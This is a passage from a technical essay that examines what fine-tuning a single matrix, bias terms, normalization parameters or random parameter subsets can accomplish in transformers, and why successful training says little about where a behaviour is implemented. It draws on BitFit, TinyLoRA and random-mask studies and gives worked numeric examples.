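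Namazifar and colleagues checked this on versions of RoBERTa-large trained for classification by replacing all biases of one kind with random numbers between −5 and 5. On SST-2, a sentiment task, accuracy stayed at 0.9644 with random key biases but fell to 0.7007 with random query biases and 0.4908 with random value biases. Training cannot make use of a parameter like the key bias, because its gradient is zero. Morrow confirmed this in a small character-level model, where the gradients of the key biases were numerically zero throughout training and the gradients of the query biases were small but not zero.

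RoPE can break the cancellation. Standard implementations add the key bias before applying the rotation, so the score for a key at distance m includes the term q·R_m b_K, where R_m is the rotation for that distance. Suppose q = b_K = (1, 0) and the rotation is 60 degrees per position. The added term is then cos(60°m), which is 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1 for distances 0 to 3. If these are the only four positions and their scores are otherwise equal, the attention weights are about 0.51, 0.31, 0.11 and 0.07, so the key bias makes the head attend more to nearby positions. Real models rotate different pairs of dimensions at different speeds, so the bias can have a more complicated effect across distances.

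*Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (2026) derives this term and finds it in a trained one-layer vision transformer that learned which of two objects was on the left. The key bias's contribution clearly varied with the distance between the objects. The condition for a consistent left-right preference still mostly held with the bias term set to zero, so the key bias was not the only cause of the model's preference. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that some models rotate only a subset of the query and key dimensions. In those models, a key bias in the unrotated dimensions should still cancel.

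Whether training key biases can install any behavior thus depends on the position encoding, which has little to do with where the model implements that behavior.

### What changes to each matrix can and cannot do

Query and key matrices determine where a head gets its information. A rank-1 update to W_Q adds (a·x_i)(b·k_j) to position i's attention score for position j. If a·x_i is nearly constant, the update acts as a query bias, and *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) notes that such a bias scores keys by their content alone. For example, it could make a head attend more to question marks, regardless of which token is attending. Scaling up the whole query matrix makes attention sharper, as *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves for any positive factor applied to the scores. Doubling scores of 2, 1 and 0 changes the attention weights from 0.665,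 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

A rank-1 update to W_K adds (b·q_i)(a·x_j) to the attention score. If a·x_j is the same at every position, the update acts as a key bias, which cancels in the softmax when the model doesn't use RoPE. An update that would work as a steering vector in the output matrix may therefore have no effect in the key matrix.

Changing an attention head's queries or keys changes how the head weights the value vectors, but not the vectors themselves. If the value vectors at two positions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the head's result is always (p, 1 − p) for some p between 0 and 1, so it can never be (2, 0). A query change may also be unable to direct most of the attention to a chosen position. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, show that no query gives the highest score to a key inside the convex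 hull of the others, meaning a key that is a weighted average of them. In a small language model, this affected between 32% and 51% of keys, depending on the layer, when normalization lacked its scaling step, and none when scaling was included. They expect the problem to matter mainly in small models.

Changing W_V or W_O does not change the head's attention weights. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) omits the output matrix because it adds no expressivity, but it uses a value matrix as wide as the stream. In an ordinary head with 128 dimensions, W_V passes on only 128 numbers per position. If these do not contain the needed information, changing W_O cannot recover it. Changing W_V can make the head carry that information, but the head can still write to the stream only along the 128 directions that W_O provides.

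*HyperMLP* (2026) argues that low-rank updates are more effective in value and output matrices than in query and key matrices. Each added rank lets the model write to the residual stream in a new direction, but reshaping attention across many contexts can be harder with so few degrees of freedom. This argument is partly intuitive. If it is right, value and output matrices have an advantage in any comparison of trained components, regardless of where the original model implements the behavior.

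MLP changes can't move information between positions, but within a position they can do a great deal. Yang and colleagues describe how an MLP with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can compute any Boolean function exactly. That requires choosing both of its matrices and having enough hidden units. Consider a two-unit MLP with up matrix [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and down matrix [1, 1]. For inputs of 0 or 1, it returns x₁ + x₂. The behavior to install is returning 1 only when exactly one input is 1:

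- Training only the up matrix works. Setting it to [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which is correct for all four inputs.
- Training only the down matrix fails. It can produce only c₁x₁ + c₂x₂, and both numbers must be 1 for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the output for (1, 1) is 2 instead of 0.

The original network did not compute this function anywhere. Training the up matrix succeeds because it can change the inputs to the nonlinearity, while training the down matrix can only recombine the nonlinearity's outputs.

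*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) calls the attention output matrix and the down projection "residual writers" and finds that their updates concentrate in a narrow set of output directions. It also describes the query, gate and up matrices as neither reading from nor writing to the residual stream directly. The claim about reading does not fit the standard architecture, where these matrices multiply the normalized stream. Unlike the outputs of the residual writers, their results must pass through a softmax or a gate before they affect what the layer writes.

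### When a change comes too late

A language model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position, and information from earlier positions reaches that position only through attention. If two prompts should lead to different answers but have identical streams at the last position after the final attention layer, the model will make the same prediction for both, whatever the weights of the final MLP and the output head. Changes that this MLP makes at earlier positions do not affect the prediction, because no later attention layer can carry them to the last position.

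A late change also leaves fewer frozen layers to redirect. In the French example, a vector that signals "write in French" is useful only before the layers that respond to it. If the trained matrix comes after those layers, it has to raise the probabilities of the right words itself. A rank-1 update to the last down projection adds multiples of one vector, which, apart from the effect of the final normalization, favors a fixed set of tokens in fixed proportions. It could raise all French words together, but this would be enough only if the frozen layers already ranked the correct French word above the others.

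The limit applies to one token at a time. Once the model produces a French word, that word becomes part of the input, and every layer processes it at the next step. A late change that affects only the first word may therefore lead to a whole answer in French, produced mostly by earlier layers.

### A formula for access

Both parts of access, receiving the needed information and influencing the output, appear in a first-order approximation of what training does. Let x_t be the input to the trained matrix at position t. If the matrix changes by ΔW, its result changes by exactly ΔW x_t, since x_t comes from frozen layers before it. Let y be the model's logits, the scores that it converts into token probabilities. The downstream Jacobian J_t lists how much each logit changes per small change in each entry of the matrix's result. For a small update,

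Δy ≈ Σ_t J_t ΔW x_t

and for a rank-1 update,

Δy ≈ Σ_t (J_t b)(a·x_t)

The update depends on the input only through a·x_t, so if a·x_t is the same for two prompts, the update adds the same vector to both. The factor J_t b measures how strongly that vector affects the output, so if J_t b is zero, the vector has no first-order effect.

For example, suppose we want to raise y by 2, where y is the logit of a French word minus that of its English counterpart. Suppose also that only one position matters and that a·x = 1. A component with J = (0.5, 0) needs b = (4, 0), while one with J = (0.05, 0) needs b = (40, 0). If J = (0, 0), no vector b works to first order. Training with a limited budget would probably favor the component with the largest J. But J describes the layers after the matrix, and x describes the layers before it. The original matrix W matters only because it helps set the point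 at which J is calculated.

The Jacobian also varies with the input, because the later layers are nonlinear. The same vector might therefore make the model answer a question in French but hardly affect its output on program code. A behavior that appears only in some contexts does not show that the trained matrix detects those contexts.

Applying the formula to the training loss instead of the logits gives the gradient. If g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's result, the predicted change in the loss is Σ_t g_t·(ΔW x_t). *How Multi-Timescale Memory Cools Optimization* (2026) uses this to predict the effect of scaling a matrix up by 1% with the other parameters fixed. Across 60 matrices, it finds that the loss is not very sensitive to this change after warmup. Normalization cancels much of a change in overall scale, so the size of an update is a poor guide to its effect.

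### Where the approximation fails

Normalization also makes the first-order formula inaccurate for large updates. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that RMSNorm's output does not depend on the overall scale of its input. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 0) and an update adds s(0, 1). After RMSNorm, the second coordinate is √2·s/√(9 + s²), while the first-order formula gives √2·s/3.

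| s | Exact | First-order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 30 | 1.41 | 14.1 |

At s = 30, the first coordinate has fallen from 1.41 to 0.14, so the added vector leaves little of the original content in the next layer's input. Strengthening a steering vector therefore doesn't increase its effect proportionally, and can damage other behavior.

Attention can cause the opposite error, making the first-order formula underestimate the effect of a change. If a head gives one position a score of 10 and another a score of 0, the second receives a weight of about 0.00005. Raising its score by 20 would increase this weight to about 0.001 under the first-order formula, but the actual weight becomes 0.99995 because the head now attends almost entirely to the second position. Similarly, a ReLU unit that outputs zero has a derivative of zero until the change is large enough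 to activate it.

Changing two matrices together can also have an effect that the formula misses. Morrow identifies joint changes to W_Q and W_K that change the scores to second order but not to first order. For example, if the two matrices were single numbers, both equal to 1, raising one by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 would cancel to first order but reduce their product from 1 to 0.75. LoRA on a single matrix has a related property because it trains a product of two matrices, B and A. B starts at zero, so the gradient for A is initially zero and the first step changes only B. That step therefore fits the adapter's output directions to input directions set by A's random initialization.

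The approximation describes the model before training, so training can still succeed when the initial Jacobian is small. The gradient is recalculated at each step, and a change in where an attention head attends or whether a unit is active can increase the matrix's influence. However, the matrix's inputs x_t for a fixed text stay the same throughout one-matrix training, because every earlier layer is frozen. If two texts give the matrix the same inputs at every position, training it cannot make its outputs for them differ.

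## Can bias terms or normalization parameters alone carry a new behavior?

Training only the bias terms of a pretrained model can bring its performance close to that of full fine-tuning on many tasks. A bias vector is constant, so it cannot compare two sentences or respond to a question on its own. Training a component can therefore produce a behavior that the component cannot perform by itself. Training normalization parameters, which only rescale and shift activations, can also have large effects.

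### Training the biases of BERT

In *BitFit*, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) worked mainly with BERT, a 2018 transformer that reads a whole text at once instead of predicting the next token. They froze every weight matrix and normalization gain, then trained all the biases, including the shifts of the normalization layers, together with a new linear classifier for each task. The biases make up 0.09% of the parameters in BERT-base and 0.08% in BERT-large.

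The tasks came from GLUE, a collection of English benchmarks. Two of them, RTE and MNLI, test textual entailment, or whether one sentence follows from another. On the validation data, BERT-base averaged 82.4 with trained biases and 82.3 with full fine-tuning, while BERT-large averaged 84.2 and 84.1. RoBERTa-base, a stronger model, did slightly worse with trained biases (84.6) than with full fine-tuning (85.3). BERT-large also did slightly worse with trained biases on the test data, scoring 80.9, compared with 81.5 and 81.8 in earlier reports of full fine-tuning.

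Ben-Zaken and colleagues also trained subsets of the biases in BERT-base:

| Trained besides the classifier | Share of parameters | RTE | MNLI | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 56.9 | 42.4 | 62.1 |
| Query biases | 0.01% | 61.4 | 74.4 | 76.6 |
| Up-projection biases | 0.03% | 66.8 | 79.9 | 80.0 |
| Query and up-projection biases | 0.04% | 68.6 | 80.4 | 81.1 |
| All biases | 0.09% | 72.3 | 81.4 | 82.4 |
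| All parameters | 100% | 70.5 | 83.5 | 82.3 |

The query biases in *BitFit* are only 9,216 numbers, 768 in each of 12 layers, and they can directly change only how much each head draws from each position. Yet training them raised accuracy on MNLI by 32 points. *BitFit* concludes that the query biases and the up-projection biases are both essential, since either alone does worse. That seems too strong, because the up-projection biases alone came within 2.4 points of the full set on average. (The paper calls the up projection the second MLP layer because it counts the attention output matrix as the first.) The key biases did not move during training, as expected from the way they cancel in the softmax.

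Changing the up-projection bias can change what a hidden unit computes because the bias is added before the nonlinearity. For inputs of 0 or 1, a unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + c) counts the ones when c = 0. When c = −1, it computes logical AND, returning 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Only the bias has changed, and the unit still relies on the frozen weights to add the inputs and on the ReLU to set negative sums to 0.

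Ben-Zaken and colleagues take their results as support for the view that fine-tuning mainly exposes knowledge from pretraining and teaches little new. This is plausible for BERT on GLUE, but it is a claim about the whole network and doesn't identify which frozen parts hold the knowledge.

### Where bias training falls short

Training only the biases worked relatively well on small datasets. With BERT-base, it beat full fine-tuning on all four GLUE tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples, but fell 2.1 points short on MNLI and 3.1 points short on QQP, which have over 360,000 examples each. Ben-Zaken and colleagues also trained BERT-base on increasingly large subsets of SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. Training only the biases gave better results with little data, but full fine-tuning overtook it as the data grew.

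On some tasks the shortfall is much larger. In *Unfreeze with Care*, Sun, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested BART-large, a transformer that reads one sequence and writes another, on semantic parsing. The task was to convert spoken-style requests, such as those about navigation or the weather, into nested structures of labels. Exact-match accuracy averaged 67.03% when only the biases were trained and 85.18% with full fine-tuning. With only about ten examples per label, the scores were 19.93% and 53.03%, so here bias training fell further behind when there was less data.

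The labels may explain part of this, since BART had probably never seen strings such as IN:GET_LOCATION during pretraining. Sun and colleagues found a similar shortfall for prefix tuning, which trains extra key and value vectors in every attention layer. They largely removed it by also training embeddings for the new labels, which raised one version from 69.46% to 82.54%. Training these embeddings might have helped the biases too. If so, the biases failed mostly at writing the answer, and their failure is not evidence about where BART analyzes sentences.

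### Mathematical reasoning with one vector per layer

GLUE tasks require a single label, and longer reasoning might need more than trained constants. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, using two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. They froze all the original weights and added a trainable vector at the end of every layer, which is equivalent to giving the layer's down projection an output bias. In Llama-3.1-8B, these vectors contain 131,072 parameters, less than 0.002% of the model's total.

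Sinii and colleagues trained the vectors with reinforcement learning. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a solution earned a reward if it contained the correct answer in a box. They compared the vectors with rank-4 LoRA and full fine-tuning under the same kind of training. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over eight attempts per problem, for models trained and tested on the same dataset.

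| Model | Dataset | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.63 | 73.84 | 76.49 | 78.91 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.26 | 79.89 | 85.41 | 86.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.08 | 70.36 | 74.24 | 76.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.03 | 87.22 | 85.41 | 87.22 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.51 | 51.39 | 53.68 | 44.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.73 | 65.27 | 69.35 | 70.44 |
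| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.76 | 22.05 | 24.32 | 27.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.51 | 50.81 | 50.40 | 52.39 |

The vectors produced most of the gain from full fine-tuning in every row. A model that solves a problem but doesn't box its answer scores zero, so part of the jump from 0.63% to 73.84% is probably a change of format. Full fine-tuning may also have performed below its best, since it scored almost 7 points lower than the vectors for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, and Sinii and colleagues acknowledge trying only a narrow range of training settings.

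The paper also tests each model on the dataset it was not trained on, bringing the total to 16 comparisons. The vectors fell short of full fine-tuning in ten. LoRA closed the gap completely in two of these, both with Llama models trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors reached 45.24%, LoRA 52.52% and full fine-tuning 52.12%. LoRA narrowed the gap in seven others and slightly widened it in one. The paper's claim that LoRA always bridges the gap is therefore too strong, but a change that depends on the input does seem to help.

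Sinii and colleagues see the results as direct evidence that the base models could already reason. This conclusion depends heavily on their working assumption that such a vector can only amplify features the network already contains. The design guarantees only that the frozen layers compute the differences between solutions, as in the experiment by Gröger and colleagues.

Sinii and colleagues then compared the trained vectors with the directions that the output head uses for individual tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vector at layer 17 pointed toward words such as "correctness" and "precision", and the one at layer 30 toward connectives such as "because". They suggest that the model uses its middle layers to verify each reasoning step. This infers what the model does at a layer from what training added there, and the evidence is thin. Later layers may transform the layer 17 vector before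 it affects any word, as they acknowledge. They also trained the vectors at all layers together, so the result doesn't show that the one at layer 17 was necessary.

### Normalization parameters in random networks

The idea that training a small set of parameters merely exposes existing abilities is hard to apply to a network that has no abilities yet. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos studied such networks in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (2020), using ResNets, which are convolutional image classifiers and not transformers. The BatchNorm layers in these networks normalize each feature by its mean and standard deviation over a batch of examples, then apply a learned gain and shift. They trained only the gains and shifts and left all other parameters, including the output layer, at their random initial values.

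On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of images, a 110-layer network reached 69.5% accuracy this way, with 8,300 of its 1.7 million parameters trained. Training all of them gave 93.3%, and guessing would give 10%. Accuracy rose with more random features, from 48% with 14 layers to 82% with 866. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a 200-layer network placed the correct class among its top five guesses for 32% of images. Training the output layer as well raised this to 57%, while training the output layer alone gave 2.7%.

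In the 110-layer network, 27% of the trained gains ended up below 0.01 in size, and setting these to zero did not affect accuracy. Training had switched off about a quarter of the random features and rescaled the others so that together they could classify images. Training an equal number of randomly chosen weights gave much lower accuracy, so the result probably depends on where the gains and shifts act.

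No part of the original network classified images, so it would be false to claim that one of its components already implemented the behavior, but the success of training doesn't show this. The gap between 69.5% and 93.3% shows that random features are a poor substitute for learned ones. BERT's close match to full fine-tuning is therefore still some evidence that pretraining supplied much of what the tasks needed.

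### GPT-2 with frozen attention and MLP layers

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, brought a similar design to a transformer. They took GPT-2, which had learned from English text, and trained it on tasks without language, such as classifying images and combining strings of bits. All the attention and MLP weights stayed frozen. People sometimes describe this as training only the normalization layers, but the experiment changed more than that. For CIFAR-10, the trained parameters were:

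- 13,056 in a new linear input layer
- 7,680 in a new linear output layer
- 36,864 gains and shifts in the normalization layers
- 49,152 in the position embeddings

Together these come to about 0.086% of the model, and the normalization parameters are only about a third of them.

The frozen model scored 100% on computing the XOR of two five-bit strings, which marks the positions where they differ. It scored 98.0% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 38.4% on ListOps, a test of evaluating nested operations on lists. Transformers with all their parameters trained scored 100%, 99.1% and 38% on the same tasks. The comparison is loose because Lu and colleagues took some of the scores for fully trained transformers from earlier work and others from three-layer models.

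XOR requires combining bits from two positions. None of the trained parameters can move information between positions, so the frozen attention layers must do it. In the trained model, first-layer attention did focus on the two bits to be combined. The query and key matrices had not changed, but the trained parameters had changed the inputs to those matrices.

A second version, with random attention and MLP weights, also solved XOR perfectly, so GPT-2 need not have learned anything like XOR from English. The random version reached 91.7% on MNIST, about what a linear classifier achieves on the raw pixels. On recalling long bit strings, it reached 75.8%, compared with 100% for the pretrained version. Pretraining therefore helped on some tasks, but the pretrained version's success alone would not have shown which ones.

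To find out which trained parameters mattered, Lu and colleagues added them one group at a time:

| Trained parameters | XOR | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 56% | 15% | 23% | 25% |
| Also normalization | 98% | 36% | 96% | 54% |
| Also input layer | 98% | 36% | 98% | 60% |
| Also position embeddings | 100% | 38% | 98% | 68% |

"Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines" concludes that the normalization parameters are generally the most important, but how important a group of parameters looks depends partly on which others are already being trained. On CIFAR-10, training the normalization parameters added 29 points of accuracy when only the output layer was already being trained, and then training the input layer added 6. But in another run, training the input and output layers with the normalization parameters frozen gave 61.5% accuracy.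 The input layer could apparently do much of what the normalization layers had done in the first comparison.

### Normalization in multimodal models

Training normalization parameters also works in larger models, with mixed results. *Tuning LayerNorm in Attention* (Zhao, Tu et al., 2023) adapted Llama 2 and Vicuna models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to answer questions about images. A vision encoder processes the image, and a linear connector maps its output into the language model's residual stream. The main method trains the normalization layers, the connector, the word embeddings and the output head, which together make up 3.78% of the 7-billion-parameter model. A simpler version trains only the normalization parameters, or 0.004% of the model, but it still relies on a connector already trained on captioned images.

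With Llama 2 7B, the main method scored 88.85 on MSCOCO, a captioning benchmark that measures similarity to human captions, compared with 65.10 for the simpler version and 65.08 for full fine-tuning. On the easiest part of POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, the simpler version scored 52.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while full fine-tuning scored 65.0%. Results on the perception part of MME, a broader test, varied between models. The simpler version scored far below full fine-tuning with Llama 2 Chat 7B (372.0 against 805.4) but above it with Llama 2 Chat 13B (824.3 against 623.3).

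Zhao and colleagues also found that leaving the connector frozen reduced performance across the captioning and question-answering benchmarks by 4.2%, while training it without the normalization layers reduced performance by 15.6%. They infer that normalization has a vital role in transferring knowledge from vision to language. The comparison supports the narrower claim that normalization parameters are a good place to train. The frozen attention layers still have to carry the information from the image to the words.

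### A theorem about normalization parameters

*The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* (Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos, 2023) proves that normalization gains and shifts can, in principle, make a sufficiently large random network reproduce any smaller network of a certain kind. The target is a fully connected ReLU network with l layers of width d, whose weight matrices have norm at most 1. The random network has 2l layers, with widths alternating between d² and d. With probability 1, some choice of gains and shifts makes it compute exactly the target's function for every input of norm at most 1.

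The proof replaces each target layer with two random ones. The matrix W₁ maps d numbers to d² numbers, and W₂ maps them back to d. A large shift after W₁ makes the input to every ReLU positive, so that the ReLUs change nothing, and a later shift subtracts what the first one added. This leaves W₂ΓW₁x, where Γ is a diagonal matrix of d² gains. If W* is the target matrix, the gains γ_k must satisfy

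Σ_k (W₂)_ik γ_k (W₁)_kj = (W*)_ij

for every entry of W*. These are d² linear equations in d² unknowns. Giannou and colleagues prove that when the entries of W₁ and W₂ are independent draws from a continuous distribution, the equations have exactly one solution with probability 1.

For d = 2, one can check this by hand with simple matrices in place of random ones:

W₁ = [[1, 1], [1, 0], [0, 1], [0, 1]], W₂ = [[1, 1, 0, 1], [1, 0, 1, 0]]

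This network returns its two inputs unchanged with gains (0, 1, 1, 0) and swaps them with gains (1, −1, −1, 0). For the input (6, 5), W₁ gives (11, 6, 5, 5), the second set of gains turns this into (11, −6, −5, 0), and W₂ maps it to (5, 6). More generally, gains of (r, p − r, s − r, q − r) produce the matrix [[p, q], [r, s]], so four gains can make the network compute any linear function of two inputs. The gains determine whether the network swaps its inputs, but the frozen matrices move the numbers between coordinates, because multiplying by a gain only rescales a number in place.

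To reproduce a target layer of width 100, which has 10,000 weights, the random replacement needs 10,000 adjustable gains, as many as the target has weights, plus 2 million frozen weights. Giannou and colleagues also give a deeper version that uses skip connections to keep the target's width, but its total number of parameters grows at the same rate. If the target has width d and low rank r, the replacement needs a width of only dr instead of d².

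The theorem's conditions are far from those in a pretrained language model. A transformer block with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream typically has two normalization layers and hence 8,192 gains, while reproducing an arbitrary 4,096 by 4,096 matrix under the theorem would take about 16.8 million. The proof also requires fully connected ReLU layers with independent random weights, but transformers have attention, and training makes their weights depend on each other. Giannou and colleagues name both transformers and the fine-tuning of trained networks as open problems.

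The theorem also doesn't show that training would find the right gains. The proof finds them by solving equations that include the target matrix, which a researcher with only training examples doesn't have. If the equations are nearly degenerate, the solution could also include very large gains. Giannou and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to gradient-based training. The evidence that training can use gains and shifts therefore comes from the experiments, since the theorem establishes only what they can express in one setting.

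### The same inference for biases and for matrices

Training BERT's biases raised its accuracy on RTE, a textual entailment benchmark, from 56.9% to 72.3%. The biases don't implement textual entailment, because a constant vector cannot compare two sentences. Fine-tuning a single weight matrix provides the same kind of evidence, so its success does not show that the matrix implements the behavior.

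A matrix, unlike a bias, responds to its input, so it is at least a candidate for implementing the behavior. But we know this from the architecture, not from the training run. In the Bayesian example, it would justify a higher prior probability but would not make a successful fine-tuning run any more informative.

Trained biases still matter. Restoring BERT's original biases would remove what the trained ones contributed, so the difference claim holds for them. The new behavior may depend on thresholds they set, just as the AND gate depends on the constant −1. But the computation also needs the frozen weights, and successful training doesn't show what the biases and the frozen weights each contribute.

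These experiments are an imperfect comparison with training a single matrix, because they all changed parameters throughout the network. Even BERT's query biases are spread over 12 layers. Ben-Zaken and colleagues describe their trained parameters as "localized across the entire parameter space", which is nearly the opposite of a claim about one location. A small share of the parameters can still be spread across the whole network. One 4,096 by 4,096 matrix lies in a single block, yet it makes up about 0.24% of a model with 7 billion parameters, roughly 60 times the share of the normalization parameters that Zhao and colleagues trained.

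The results therefore show what a type of parameter can do when training can adjust it everywhere, and a change at one location may do much less. In Sun and colleagues' semantic parsing experiments, for example, prefix tuning reached an average accuracy between 67% and 70% with trained prefixes in all layers. With prefixes in only the top two decoder layers, accuracy fell to 41.38%.

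## Does it matter which parameters are trained when only a few are?

Researchers who train only biases or normalization gains choose those parameters for their role in the network, but one can also choose parameters at random. Training a random subset often works as well as full fine-tuning if the subset is large enough and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is suitable. There is no reason to think a behavior is located in randomly chosen weights, so these experiments show fairly directly that successful fine-tuning is weak evidence about where a behavior is located. The choice of parameters and the kind of training still matter somewhat.

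### Random masks

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, tested this on OPT, a family of language models. Before training, they drew a random mask over the query and value matrices of every block. The mask made each entry trainable with a small probability p, and the rest stayed frozen throughout training. Only the choice of entries within these matrices was random, since they chose the matrix types in advance.

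They trained models of three sizes on 11 datasets, with 1,000 examples from each. Eight datasets come from SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and the others test sentiment (SST-2) and reading (SQuAD and DROP). The table gives average scores, and each percentage is a share of the model's parameters.

| Model | All parameters | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 62.36 | 62.06 | 60.59 | 57.03 |
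| OPT-1.3b | 70.16 | 70.88 | 70.34 | 66.68 |
| OPT-13b | 75.82 | 75.83 | 76.06 | 75.15 |

Differences of about a point mean little here. In OPT-13b, the score on a single dataset, CB, varied between 76.2 and 89.3 as the mask went from 5% to 10%, enough to move the average by more than a point.

Xu and Zhang observe that larger models tolerate sparser masks, but a given percentage of a larger model is also more parameters. About 130,000 parameters make up 0.1% of the smallest model, 0.01% of the middle one and 0.001% of the largest. With that many parameters trained, each model came within 0.7 points of full fine-tuning or beat it, so the number of trained parameters may matter more than the percentage.

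More data also raises the number of parameters that need to be trained. On MultiRC, a reading task, OPT-1.3b trained on all 27,300 examples scored 81.2 when every parameter was trained, 80.1 when 0.1% were, and 72.2 when 0.001% were.

Sparse masks worked only with unusually high learning rates, probably because each parameter has to move further when fewer are trained. Suppose the output has to change by 1, and moving any parameter by 1 changes the output by 0.001. If 10,000 parameters are trainable, each has to move by 0.1. If only 100 are, each has to move by 10. The optimizer moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, so reaching the solution in the same number of steps takes a rate 100 times higher. The best rates fit this well. In the smallest and largest models, the best rate on most tasks was 100 times higher (0.1 instead of 0.001) when 100 times fewer parameters were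 trained (0.001% instead of 0.1%).

The arrangement of the trained entries also affected the score. When Xu and Zhang trained whole columns of the matrices instead of scattered entries, OPT-13b's score with 0.001% of the parameters trained fell from 75.15 to 71.47.

### Why did random subsets do worse in BERT?

Ben-Zaken and colleagues had reached a less favorable conclusion about random subsets. They trained a random sample of parameters from across BERT-base, equal in number to its biases (0.09% of the total). The average GLUE score was 78.5, compared with 82.4 when they trained the biases. Sampling whole rows and columns did slightly better than sampling scattered entries, at 79.5, which is the opposite of the pattern in OPT. Still, training random parameters gave about four fifths of the improvement that training the biases gave over training the classifier alone.

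Model size doesn't explain the disagreement. OPT-125m is about as large as BERT-base, yet its random masks at 0.1% averaged 62.06, compared with 60.93 for the biases. The task doesn't explain it either, at least for SST-2, which both studies trained on in full. On SST-2, the biases scored higher than the random subset in BERT-base (92.1 vs. 90.5) but lower than the random mask in OPT-125m (90.8 vs. 91.6).

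The learning rate is a plausible explanation, but the papers don't establish it. Ben-Zaken and colleagues tried rates from 0.0001 to 0.001 for the biases but did not state which rates they used for the random subsets. The best rate for the biases was 0.0001 on several tasks, including MNLI. In OPT-125m, the best rate for a random mask of similar density was usually 0.001. If the random subsets in BERT were trained at the rates that suited the biases, they were probably undertrained on some tasks.

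The two studies also chose their random parameters from different parts of the model. A random draw from all of BERT includes many parameters in the word embeddings, where a parameter has no effect unless its word appears in the text. Xu and Zhang avoided this by using only query and value matrices. BERT also had a new classifier, while OPT answered prompts. Separating these explanations would require testing both kinds of mask on one model, with a full search over learning rates for each.

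### How thirteen numbers can change a whole model

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* introduces TinyLoRA, which reduces the number of trained parameters much further. It starts from the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into channels. Each channel measures the input along one direction, multiplies the result by a fixed strength and writes it along one output direction. TinyLoRA takes the r strongest channels of each matrix W and freezes their input directions V, strengths Σ and output directions U. The main experiments use r = 2.

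An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains a small r by r matrix that mixes these channels. TinyLoRA builds that matrix out of fixed random matrices P₁ to P_u and trains only their weights v₁ to v_u:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Suppose the two strengths are 10 and 5, the only random matrix is P₁ = [[0.5, 0], [1, 0.2]], and training sets v₁ to 0.1. An input with 1 on the first channel and 0 on the second originally produces 10 units along the first output direction. The update adds 0.5 units along each output direction. Training can scale this addition up or down, but P₁ fixes its proportions.

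The last step is to share v between matrices. If every matrix in the model uses the same v and u is 1, the model has a single trainable number.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* applies this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the math word problems of GSM8K. The model scored 76% before training. After reinforcement learning, it scored 91% with 13 trained numbers (26 bytes) and 95% with 120.

A later table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K and the model with 13 trained numbers at 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. According to the caption, the scores for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models come from an earlier study, Zeng and colleagues (2025). The paper doesn't explain why its own baseline is lower, at 76%. A different prompt or way of extracting answers could account for the gap, in which case part of the 15 points may be due to format. The trained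 models in the later table also learned from a harder set of problems.

In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) reran a slightly simplified TinyLoRA on ten models. They could not distinguish its gains on the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5 from noise, and even ordinary LoRA raised the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's MATH-500 score by only 2.9 points. They did not train that model on GSM8K alone, so this is not an exact replication, but the results are a reason to doubt that the model had 15 points to gain.

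Results from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B are better evidence that tiny updates can work. With reinforcement learning, training four parameters raised its MATH-500 score by 6.9 points, training 256 raised it by 16.9, and LoRA with 81 million raised it by 28.5. Training two parameters raised the score by only 2.2 points, less than the 4.8 from training one, so chance seems to affect the results considerably at this scale.

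### Few parameters are not few places

These results don't show that mathematical ability sits in 13 parameters, because each trained parameter can alter millions of weights at once. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 blocks, and TinyLoRA can change seven matrices in each, or 196 in total. The sizes in the later table include 13, 49 and 196 parameters, which would fit one parameter per 16 matrices, per four matrices and per matrix.

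| Change | Numbers trained | Weights changed | Matrices changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 LoRA on one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix | 8,192 | up to 16.8 million | 1 |
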